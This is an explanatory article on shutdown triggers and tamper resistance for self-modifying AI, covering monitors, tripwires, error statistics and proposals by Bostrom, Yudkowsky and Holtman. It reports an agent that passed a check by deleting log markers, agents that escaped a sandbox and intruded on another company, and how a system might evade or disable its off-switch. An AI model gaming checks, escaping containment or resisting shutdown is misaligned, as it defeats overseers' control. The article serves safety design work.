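# When a Self-Modifying AI Should Be Shut Down: Trigger Conditions and Tamper Resistance

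## What a shutdown mechanism is and what self-modification changes

A shutdown mechanism stops an AI system when some condition holds. Engineers have long fitted similar devices to boilers and reactors, and could generally assume that the machine would not alter the device. But an AI system that can rewrite its own code, retrain itself or build the model that replaces it may be able to change the condition, the instrument that checks the condition, or the switch, whether or not anyone intended this. Designers of AI shutdown mechanisms therefore have to decide what the condition should be and how it can survive the changes the system makes to itself.

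*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small self-modifying system. The system was a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Its task was to edit its own code to get better at editing code. It went through eighty rounds, which took about two weeks on one of its two tests.

Scores and time limits would have been poor signals for stopping the run. The purpose of the experiment was to raise the score, so a rising score could hardly have been a reason to stop. A falling score would have been unreliable, because twice in the run an agent scored below its parent but had descendants that were better than any earlier agent. A time limit is simple, and each execution had one, but it doesn't measure what the agent is doing.

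### The five parts

The pressure cut-out on a boiler is a simple example of a complete shutdown mechanism. The condition is steam pressure above a set limit, and the sensor is a diaphragm that the steam pushes against. The decision step is a switch that opens automatically once the diaphragm has moved far enough. The action is cutting the current to the fuel valve, which a spring then closes. In the resulting state, the burner is off, the vessel is hot but cooling, and the building has no heat until someone resets the cut-out by hand.

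Each part can fail while the other four work. An installer may set the limit higher than the vessel can bear. Sludge may block the pipe to the diaphragm, keeping the diaphragm at low pressure even when the boiler's pressure is high. A caretaker tired of needless stops may bypass the switch with a wire. The valve may stick. Even if the boiler shuts down as designed, doing so in January may leave a hospital with frozen pipes.

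An AI system has the same parts, though they are less neatly arranged. The condition (also called the trigger condition or trigger) might be a test score or an attempt to open a forbidden file. The sensor might be a log, or a second model that reads the first model's output. A software rule or a person looking at a screen may make the decision. The action may end a process or cut the power. The resulting state has to include whatever the system had already started, such as copies of itself and half-finished changes to other people's software.

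Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs partial versions of this on its internal AI agents. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a live monitor checks agents' actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones. In August 2026 it stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A separate review of finished work flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about fifty of which reach a human. The live monitor has a sensor and decides automatically, but it halts only a single step of work, not the agent itself.

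### Three kinds of self-modification

A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, tools, weights or goals, or builds its own replacement. Distinguishing three routes to self-modification helps in designing a shutdown switch.

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that feeds the model text, gives it tools and carries out its commands. The program is a set of text files, so an agent that can write code can rewrite them. Some agents modify themselves in the middle of a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, and Gödel Agent, which uses "monkey patching", replacing a program's functions in memory as it runs. A check that compares the files on disk with an approved copy could miss a change made in memory.

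A system can also change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, by starting or steering further training. Its behaviour may then change while the surrounding program stays the same. A reviewer can read the lines changed by a program edit, but has to infer from tests what a training run has changed, because the run leaves billions of slightly different numbers.

An AI can also build a successor, meaning any later version, copy or new system that it produces, without altering the original. Current models already do parts of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Anthropic's model averaged roughly a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about fifty-twofold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

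How far each route reaches into a shutdown mechanism depends mostly on where the parts sit and what the system has permission to touch:

| Part | Editing code and tools | Further training | Building a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The system can rewrite it if it sits in a file the system can write to | The wording stays, but a limit chosen for the old model may mean little for the new one | The old condition covers the old system only, unless someone extends it |
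| Sensor | The system can change the logs that the sensor reads | Behaviour under test can change, and so can the internal patterns a monitor looks for | The successor has no sensor until someone attaches one |
| Decision | An automatic rule in the same program is within reach; a person is within reach only through what that person sees | Training changes the decision if the model itself makes it | Someone has to settle who holds authority over the new system |
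| Action | The system can delete a stop command that its own program carries out, but not a power switch it cannot access | The model may obey a spoken or written order to stop less reliably; a killed process still ends | Stopping the old system leaves the new one running |
| Resulting state | Scheduled jobs may start the system again | A return to the earlier model needs a saved copy of its weights | A working successor may be part of what remains |

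The successor column differs from the others because a shutdown mechanism can be fully intact and stop the system it was fitted to while a dangerous successor keeps running elsewhere.

None of this requires the system to mind being stopped. But a system that pursues a goal can usually do more towards it while running than after being switched off, so staying on may be useful to it whatever the goal is. It would only need enough foresight to predict that being switched off would leave its task unfinished, not a fear of death.

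### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the best-known statement of the idea, which the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it would design better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion."

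Companies now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone, as the Associated Press explains in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Anthropic uses the strict definition, which requires a system able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that the process is years old under the loose definition, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anyone who proposes to stop a system "at recursive self-improvement" has to say which definition they mean, because only the loose one has been met so far.

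### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The coding agent from the opening example falls between the two. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. No workable version existed until capable language-model agents arrived, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test because they regard such proofs as impossible in practice. For instance, a tool for running tests that is tuned to one setup may confuse a coding agent that works in another, even though such tools seem clearly useful.

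The run begins with one agent, a small Python program that connects a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Each round selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be selected, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add. It then receives that proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.

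The loop then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and on a larger set if it does well enough. It discards agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code. It adds the rest to the archive, including mediocre ones, because a poor version is sometimes the ancestor of a good one.

After eighty rounds, the agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It scored 38.0% on the fifty Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so some of the apparent gain did not carry over to the full benchmark. The agent's changes to itself were simple. It added a tool for replacing a few lines of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and it began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model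 choose the best.

Newer models score far higher, but a comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the main experiment still matters. When the original, unimproved agent made all the modifications, progress came early and then tapered off. The full system kept improving, as one would expect if better agents were also better at improving agents. That is recursion in a modest sense, within a single skill and with the underlying model held fixed.

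In the experiment, the agent could change its own program but not the model's weights or the procedure that kept the archive and chose the parents. It ran inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limited its effect on the host computer. Even so, in one run an agent scored well by removing the log markers that a check relied on instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. A sensor that relies on a system's own records is partly inside that system, even if the switch is well protected.

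Not every boundary was a safety measure. Zhang and colleagues fixed the outer procedure to save money on computing, and they identify letting the agent rewrite that procedure and retrain its model as promising future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents, that already make the modification procedure itself editable. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but they did not build one.

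### How much of AI development AI now does

AI already does part of the work of building its successors at the leading companies. Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a more useful figure because it covers the company's research and development, not just coding. Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as IT之家 reports. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, and Claude models did the grading.

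Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." that in October 2026 the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI made 91.3% of its code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that a month later Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in its recent gains. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu was using the loose definition.

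People still direct most of this work. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. In the company's most striking demonstration, agents designed every experiment in a safety project, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. AI has done worse in tests without that help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had found, and the best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain. But inspection of the work is moving to AI as well. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are added, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

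## What counts as a trigger: kinds of condition and their errors

When an AI writes code faster than people can read it, they can't judge each change before letting it continue, so they must decide beforehand which observations will stop it. Choosing a trigger also means choosing which errors to accept, because a condition that rarely misses a real danger usually stops a lot of harmless work too.

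### Triggers, alarms and bans

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), which argues that no general procedure can guarantee control of a superintelligent system, describes one family of safeguards as triggers that shut an AI down "if it gets too dangerous". That phrase states a trigger's purpose, but no instrument measures "too dangerous". An exact trigger specifies a quantity that a sensor can measure, sets a limit on it, and stops the system when the reading crosses that limit. A statute that orders a shutdown needs the same elements.

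*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a very simple trigger condition. A small classifier scores each sequence of text, and if the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing its answer.

The score is a proxy for the danger. A designer wants to stop a model that is about to help an attacker, but the sensor reports only a number, such as 0.93. A false trip occurs when the number is high but nothing dangerous is happening, and a missed trip occurs when the danger is real but the number stays low.

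An alarm alerts people but leaves the system running. OpenAI uses one to monitor its staff's coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, and none reached the highest level. Safety and security staff reviewed the alerts. Because the monitor checked actions after they happened, an agent doing something serious could have continued until a person read the alert and intervened.

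A trigger is a mechanism that acts automatically when a condition is met, whereas a ban only forbids something. A governor that cuts a lorry's fuel at 90 kilometres an hour is a trigger, but a speed limit is only a ban. Similarly, a rule that an agent must not open the payroll file is only a ban until someone adds software that ends the agent's process if the agent tries to open the file.

Some arrangements combine a trigger with an alarm. The monitor that OpenAI built for models working on long tasks can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the monitor was wrong.

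### Bostrom's tripwires

A tripwire is a trigger that a machine checks and acts on without waiting for a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of tripwires in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists three types. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a confined AI that pick up escape attempts, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires test the AI regularly and shut the project down if it shows new abilities, improves suspiciously fast or comes close to some limit. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for changes such as a shift in how it represents its final values.

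Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, add that the testers would work without the system's knowledge. They might also set "honey pots", opportunities for misconduct that would expose an untrustworthy system if it took them. LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry defines the term more narrowly, as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment, meaning goals the developers did not intend. Bostrom's ability tripwires would also stop a well-meaning system if it became capable enough.

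Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful, particularly during development and together with other safeguards. But he expected that an advanced AI might subvert them in ways nobody had anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with a device that kept interrupting them and undermine it themselves. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises a more basic difficulty: developers may be unable to say which signs would give a dangerous AI away, and an AI that wants to stay hidden would make those signs harder to find. (Conitzer's own proposal is a tripwire that the AI wants to set off.)

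*Superintelligence 13* also points out that tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. They don't provide a safe way to use it, and a less careful project may overtake the one that stopped. This is a fair objection to relying on tripwires alone, but a weaker objection to having them at all, since a boiler needs a safety cut-out even though the cut-out doesn't heat the building.

### What a trigger can observe

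Bostrom's types cover what a system can do, what it does and what happens inside it. A designer can also set a trigger on harm that has already occurred, on interference with the shutdown mechanism, or on the absence of an expected signal.

Capability triggers can act before anyone is harmed. A piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, proposes pairing each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. The piece also proposes tying each trigger to a plausible threat, which rules out triggers for abilities that are merely impressive. Tests this hard are expensive, so developers will be tempted to run them rarely, and a self-modifying system may gain an ability between two of them. Capability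 triggers also miss the danger from systems with ordinary abilities but excessive permissions, such as a mediocre coding agent that can delete a company's records because it has the password.

Behaviour is easier to establish, because people can check the log afterwards to see whether the agent tried to open a forbidden file. But a trigger based on single actions can miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting machines, describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. Setting the trigger on the sequence of steps can help. Perez reports that a monitor built by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. Someone still had to decide beforehand what counted as a violation.

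Some monitors examine a model's written reasoning or its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. They are useful because a model might conceal its objectives, in which case its outputs alone could mislead (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*). These monitors can work well where examples are plentiful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

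Examples of an AI sabotaging its successor's safety tests are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to recognise a danger from very few examples. They found that adding many harmless examples generally works better than keeping the harmless and dangerous groups equal. Having a language model write extra dangerous examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Both techniques still need at least a few real dangerous examples to start from.

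A trigger based on harm already done doesn't require knowing what the AI intends. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, as Perez recounts, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This trigger is probably the easiest to justify to a sceptical manager because evidence of damage is hard to dispute, but it comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

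Interference with the shutdown mechanism is a more promising trigger, because an agent working on ordinary code has few good reasons to edit its monitor or its stop command. False alarms should be rare except during maintenance. This trigger would have applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed log markers. But it would miss a system that does damage with the permissions it already has and leaves the mechanism alone.

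The remaining kind of trigger shuts the system down when a signal stops arriving, rather than when one arrives. A dead man's handle works the same way, stopping a train when the driver lets go. A cut cable or a crashed monitor therefore stops the system instead of leaving it running unwatched.

Designers can apply the same rule to self-modification by refusing every change that lacks a positive result. The gate in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) adopts a change only if it brings a verified gain in correct answers and survives a red team, which attacks the system to find its faults. The model proposing the change cannot edit these criteria. A check of the gate's rules covered all 72 possible combinations of inputs. In a trial on a small model, accuracy on unseen problems rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate change that would have lowered it.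 A harmful change could still get through if it raised the score and the red team overlooked the harm. A running signal has a similar weakness because it shows that the sender is working, not that it is safe. A network fault that interrupts the signal will also stop a safe system.

### Automatic stops and human judgement

Some failures happen faster than people can respond. In one of Perez's scenarios, a trading agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. People can also be slow to respond to a hazard they can see. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

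Human overseers are slow, and they also tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Their attention fades when a process rarely needs them. An automatic trigger doesn't have this problem, but it can't recognise a danger that its designers failed to describe, or notice that an apparent intruder at the server is a technician replacing a cable, as a person may.

A person deciding whether to shut down the system may be under pressure from a deadline, an angry manager, or the AI's own persuasion. Such pressure can't affect a tripwire at the moment it trips, but it can affect the people who set its limit beforehand and those who decide what to do afterward. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by raising the limit and restarting the system, until the safeguard was pointless.

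Perez notes that it is sometimes safest for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person. This solves the problem of speed, but it matters a great deal who the person is. In OpenAI's arrangement for long tasks, the user whose work has just stopped judges whether the stop was a mistake. This is convenient and perhaps good enough for ordinary programming. For a system that is building its successor, it would be better if someone who doesn't need the run to finish decided whether to restart it.

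### How many trips are real

Suppose one self-modification in 10,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also trips on 1% of the harmless ones. In a million modifications, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 99 of them. It also trips on 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false trips. Operators therefore see 10,098 trips, of which about one in a hundred comes from a dangerous modification.

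In general, if *p* is the share of modifications that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones on which it trips, then

share of trips that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Keeping *p* at one in 10,000 and *c* at 99%, only the false-trip rate changes in this table:

| False-trip rate | Real trips per million modifications | False trips per million | Share of trips that are real |
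|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Half the trips are real when the false-trip rate is about equal to the rate of danger. So the rarer the danger, the fewer harmless cases a test can trip on before most of its trips are false. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because going from 99% to 100% would add only one real trip to the 99 in each row.

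These numbers matter because operators learn from the trips they see. With the test in the top row, there is about a four in five chance that an operator will not have seen a real trip after twenty trips. After a hundred, the chance is still more than one in three. An operator who overrode every trip would be right 99 times out of 100, and colleagues would see this as sound judgement.

Obeying the trigger could still be the right policy. In the top row there are about 101 false trips for each real one, so obeying is worthwhile if letting a dangerous modification through is more than 101 times as bad as a needless stop. For a dangerous successor, it may well be. But the operator's team loses the day's work when it stops, while the harm from a dangerous successor would fall largely on other people. In the bottom row the conflict almost disappears, because obeying is worthwhile even if letting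 the modification through is only a tenth as bad as a stop.

Overrides also reduce the share of dangerous modifications that are stopped. If operators act on a random half of the alarms, a test that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous modifications stops only about 50. A cruder test that catches 60 would stop more if operators always acted on it.

People may not act on a trigger even when the rule is clear and they have the means to follow it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach to the runway is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. Fear of false trips can also weaken a mechanism before anyone uses it. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it expected pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled.

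Monitors now in use or under test differ widely on this measure. Alfano and colleagues set their classifier to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and their catch rate carried over from passages to whole sessions, roughly one flag in 540 would be real. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer flags, since they calibrated on difficult harmless sessions, but a flag like this is still a poor reason to shut anything down, though it can justify a closer look. Anthropic's live monitor stopped about one action in 47,000, and its false-trip rate can't be much higher than that because the total includes false trips. It still made over 21,000 stops in one month, and that total doesn't show how many were correct or how many dangerous actions it missed.

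Having a second model check uncertain cases can reduce both false triggers and missed ones. The Gemini classifiers decide alone when their score is very high or very low, and pass the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a full language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that this combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Its error measure weighted false triggers most heavily, which suits a product that must not keep refusing honest customers. For a system that rewrites itself, a designer might reasonably give missed triggers the most weight instead.

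### Errors over many modifications

A self-improving system goes through the test again with every change. If the test misses 1% of dangerous changes, it has only about a 37% chance of catching all of the first hundred. To keep the total risk within bounds over an unlimited run, the miss rate has to shrink as the run goes on.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a limit on how many safe changes a gate can accept while keeping out dangerous ones. The gate classifies each proposed change as safe or unsafe, and accepts or rejects it accordingly. Let δ be the share of dangerous changes that the gate accepts. If safe and dangerous changes look partly alike to the gate, the share of safe changes it accepts is at most *C*δ^β, where *C* and β are constants and β lies between 0 and 1. Reducing δ towards zero therefore forces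 the share of safe changes accepted towards zero too.

Suppose a gate uses one measurement, on which safe and dangerous changes differ by one standard deviation on average. If it lets through one in a million dangerous changes, it will accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. With a difference of three standard deviations, the same formula gives about 40,000. A sensor that separates the two groups better therefore helps far more than careful adjustment of the threshold on a poor one. The stricter claim, that bounded risk eventually halts improvement, holds when the missed-trip rate falls as a power of the number of steps, but not for some slower schedules.

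Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tested eighteen classifiers on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles, and none met both requirements. One fixed gate let through 37% of the dangerous changes while accepting only 42% of the safe ones. Another, which retrained on the accumulating data, rejected every change after step 42. This blocked all later dangerous changes but also stopped the robot from improving, and a company using such a gate would soon switch the gate off. The robot's controller has just 240 adjustable numbers and the changes were random, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how large it would be for a modern AI.

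Scrivens avoids the trade-off by measuring how far the new version has moved from one already known to be safe. If the safe version's behaviour can change by a margin *m* before it becomes unsafe, and *L* is the most that behaviour can change for each unit of change in the parameters, then every version within a distance *m*/*L* is also safe. The gate rejects anything further away, even if it is harmless. On the robot, it accepted all 500 small changes, and all of them were safe. Progress is slow, however, because guided improvement inside one such region raised performance by about 3%, and going further means checking a new starting point. For a language model with seven billion parameters, Scrivens could only estimate *L*, so the guarantee there depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

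### How process plants handle the same trade-off

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with false and missed trips for decades. A missed trip can cause an explosion. A false trip is expensive, and it is also dangerous because an abrupt halt can release hazardous material, so engineers can't just make every sensor as sensitive as possible.

The plant's automatic protection is the safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. It brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. As Perez explains, technical standards and operating licences specify the thresholds in advance. Operators therefore don't have to debate whether the pressure is too high. In a common design, loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards the safe state. Operators can respond to an alarm before the automatic shutdown, and relief valves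 and physical containment provide further protection if the shutdown fails.

Engineers reduce errors further by combining several sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real emergencies and trips falsely in 1% of normal checks, and the sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, missed emergencies fall to one in 10,000 but false trips rise to about 2%. If both must trip to stop it, missed emergencies rise to about 2% and false trips fall to one in 10,000. If two out of three must trip, both kinds of error fall to about 3 in 10,000.

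If the earlier example used the same vote, a self-modification would cause a trip only when at least two of three independent tests flagged it. This would catch nearly all of the 100 dangerous changes in a million and reduce false trips from 9,999 to about 300. About one trip in four would be real.

Plants also need their protection to work on the rare occasions when it is needed. Engineers call the chance that it won't the probability of failure on demand. The international standard IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into levels by this probability. At level 1 a function may fail in at most one demand in ten, at level 2 in one in a hundred, and at level 3 in one in a thousand. A stuck valve looks exactly like a working one until someone needs it, so reliability depends heavily on regular testing. For a single device with a hidden-fault rate λ and a time *T* between tests, the probability of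 failure on demand is roughly λ*T*/2. A valve that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years will fail about 1% of demands if staff test it every year, and fewer than 0.1% if they test it every month.

AI developers can borrow much of this. They can set limits before a run starts, use monitors that work in different ways, and stage incidents to see whether the monitors respond. OpenAI already does something like staging incidents, since many of its 1,000 moderate alerts came from its own staff testing the system.

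A plant's engineers can estimate how often pressure will rise too high from long experience with similar equipment, but nobody has comparable records for dangerous self-modifications. The figure of one in 10,000 used above is only an assumption. Retraining can also change the behaviour that a monitor measures, so a test result from last month may no longer apply.

A boiler does not model its cut-out, so its pressure is the same whether or not the diaphragm can register it. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through momentum and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Process plants have faced this kind of opposition only from people. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers.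 They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

The assumption of independent errors fails against such an opponent. A system that has learned what its testers look for may pass every test at once, whereas sludge in one pipe doesn't block the other two. If half of all dangerous modifications came from a system like that, a two-out-of-three vote would catch about half of the total, and adding more tests of the same kind would not raise that share.

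## Triggers set on self-improvement itself

Developers who can't say which danger to test for can still measure how fast a system is changing. Several proposals would stop or pause a system that is improving too far or too fast, whatever it is getting better at. Such a trigger could work even if the system passes every test for a particular danger, as long as it can't also hide its improvement.

Some of these proposals would halt a running system, while others would halt a company's work on training and building its next model. A company can halt that work while its current models keep serving customers, and it can shut down one runaway experiment without delaying the next model.

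### Controlled ascent

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that would benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed "controlled ascent", a way to halt a running system. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden burst of self-improvement that carries an AI far beyond human ability. Whether one begins depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how well its programmers have taught it to behave, so a takeoff could begin long before they had finished teaching it. Controlled ascent would hold the AI back while they caught up.

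The trigger is an "improvements counter" that goes up by one whenever the system creates or improves a rule of thumb, tunes a setting successfully or makes a discovery. In Yudkowsky's example, the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the program pages the programmers, saves the system and shuts it down. The program checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve a great deal between hourly checks.

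A more general version of this trigger counts improvements that no programmer has yet approved. If programmers are watching a period of rapid improvement and see nothing wrong, they can keep approving the changes, and the system continues at full speed. If they are all away, unapproved changes build up until the system pauses to wait for them.

Yudkowsky came to think an immediate shutdown was too drastic. In his revised scheme, the programmers might get a first alert at 10,000 improvements. At 50,000 the system stops improving itself but stays on, and at 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. For an AI of middling intelligence, he would make pausing and shutting down the AI's own goals, and a separate piece of code would shut it down at 51,050 if it hadn't complied.

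He still called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard". It counts a brilliant improvement the same as a trivial one, and it would miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. A system might also delete the counter after mistaking the unexplained code for a bug. A more mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat that as a fault to repair.

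Yudkowsky thought that beyond a certain point the safeguard would work only if the AI accepted the reason for it, which is that growing too much without outside guidance could make the AI unfriendly. Even then, he expected the AI to accept a temporary delay but probably not a permanent one.

He nevertheless recommended a counter for every recursively self-improving system, since it is easy to build. Almost every alert would be a false alarm, with no takeoff underway, but he thought programmers would want to be present for any rapid improvement rather than find out the next morning. A more serious weakness is that the counter doesn't measure the quality of changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine made about six changes to itself a day for two weeks, so it would never have reached a limit of fifty normal days' changes, although its score on one benchmark more than doubled.

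### Holtman's interlock

A counter reacts to improvements that have already happened. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an interlock that can stop an agent when it first works out how to become much more powerful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.)

The agent records what it observes and learns from the record to predict how the world will respond to its actions. At every time step it uses these predictions to build a simulated future, which Holtman calls the planning world, starting from the present situation. It then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward in that simulation. The expected total is

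*U* = E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …],

where *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action that this policy recommends for the present situation, and at the next step it builds a new planning world and searches again.

The interlock starts in "go" mode and changes permanently to "stop" if someone presses the stop button, the agent has run for more than a set number of steps, or *U* exceeds a limit, *U*max. In stop mode the agent does nothing, though Holtman notes that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown routine. The limit on *U* guards against an intelligence explosion. *U* rises when the agent finds that it could achieve far more of its goal, whether through better reasoning or more resources, so Holtman treats it as a measure of the agent's power.

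Suppose an agent earns one point for each paperclip and makes 10 at every step, with γ set at 0.99. If it expects to continue forever, *U* is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000. Its designers set *U*max at 5,000. The agent then finds that it could spend 100 steps building a better machine, making no paperclips during that time, and afterwards make 200 at every step. The value of that plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 200/(1 − 0.99), or about 7,300. Because this exceeds *U*max, the interlock stops the agent as soon as it calculates the value, before it builds anything.

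An agent that wanted paperclips might plan around such an interlock. To avoid this, Holtman leaves all the interlocks out of the planning world, the simulation the agent uses to choose its real actions. In that simulation, the agent goes on making paperclips after somebody presses the button and after *U* passes the limit, so it gains nothing by protecting itself from a stop. Holtman calls this planning "counterfactual" because the agent plans for a world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one.

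The design depends on several assumptions. The agent's predictions have to be reasonably accurate, because an agent that underestimates what a new machine will do calculates too low a value of *U*. The agent also has to find the powerful plan in its search before it starts carrying the plan out, and a real agent can only search approximately. Designers have to choose a *U*max that doesn't stop ordinary good work, and the hardware that runs the calculation has to stay intact.

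*U* also measures power only in terms of the agent's reward. Holtman suggests capping the reward at each step so that the agent has less to gain from faking a huge one. With a cap of *M*, *U* can never exceed *M*/(1 − γ), so designers who want both safeguards have to set *U*max below that figure. Otherwise the interlock can never trip on power, however capable the agent becomes.

Holtman acknowledges that some dangers remain. The agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere with the button, for instance if it plans to threaten people and expects them to try to press it. The interlock counts the combined power of the agent and anything it builds, so it may stop the agent before a powerful successor is finished. But if the total passes the limit only after the successor has started running, the original agent stops and the successor keeps running, a problem Holtman regards as unsolved.

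### What the companies promise

Large AI companies have set thresholds for halting or slowing AI self-improvement. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, which covers its models' most dangerous abilities. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post from 2026, quotes the framework's second version. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months.

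If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if they aren't working yet. The sentence also doesn't require OpenAI to switch off the model that crossed the threshold.

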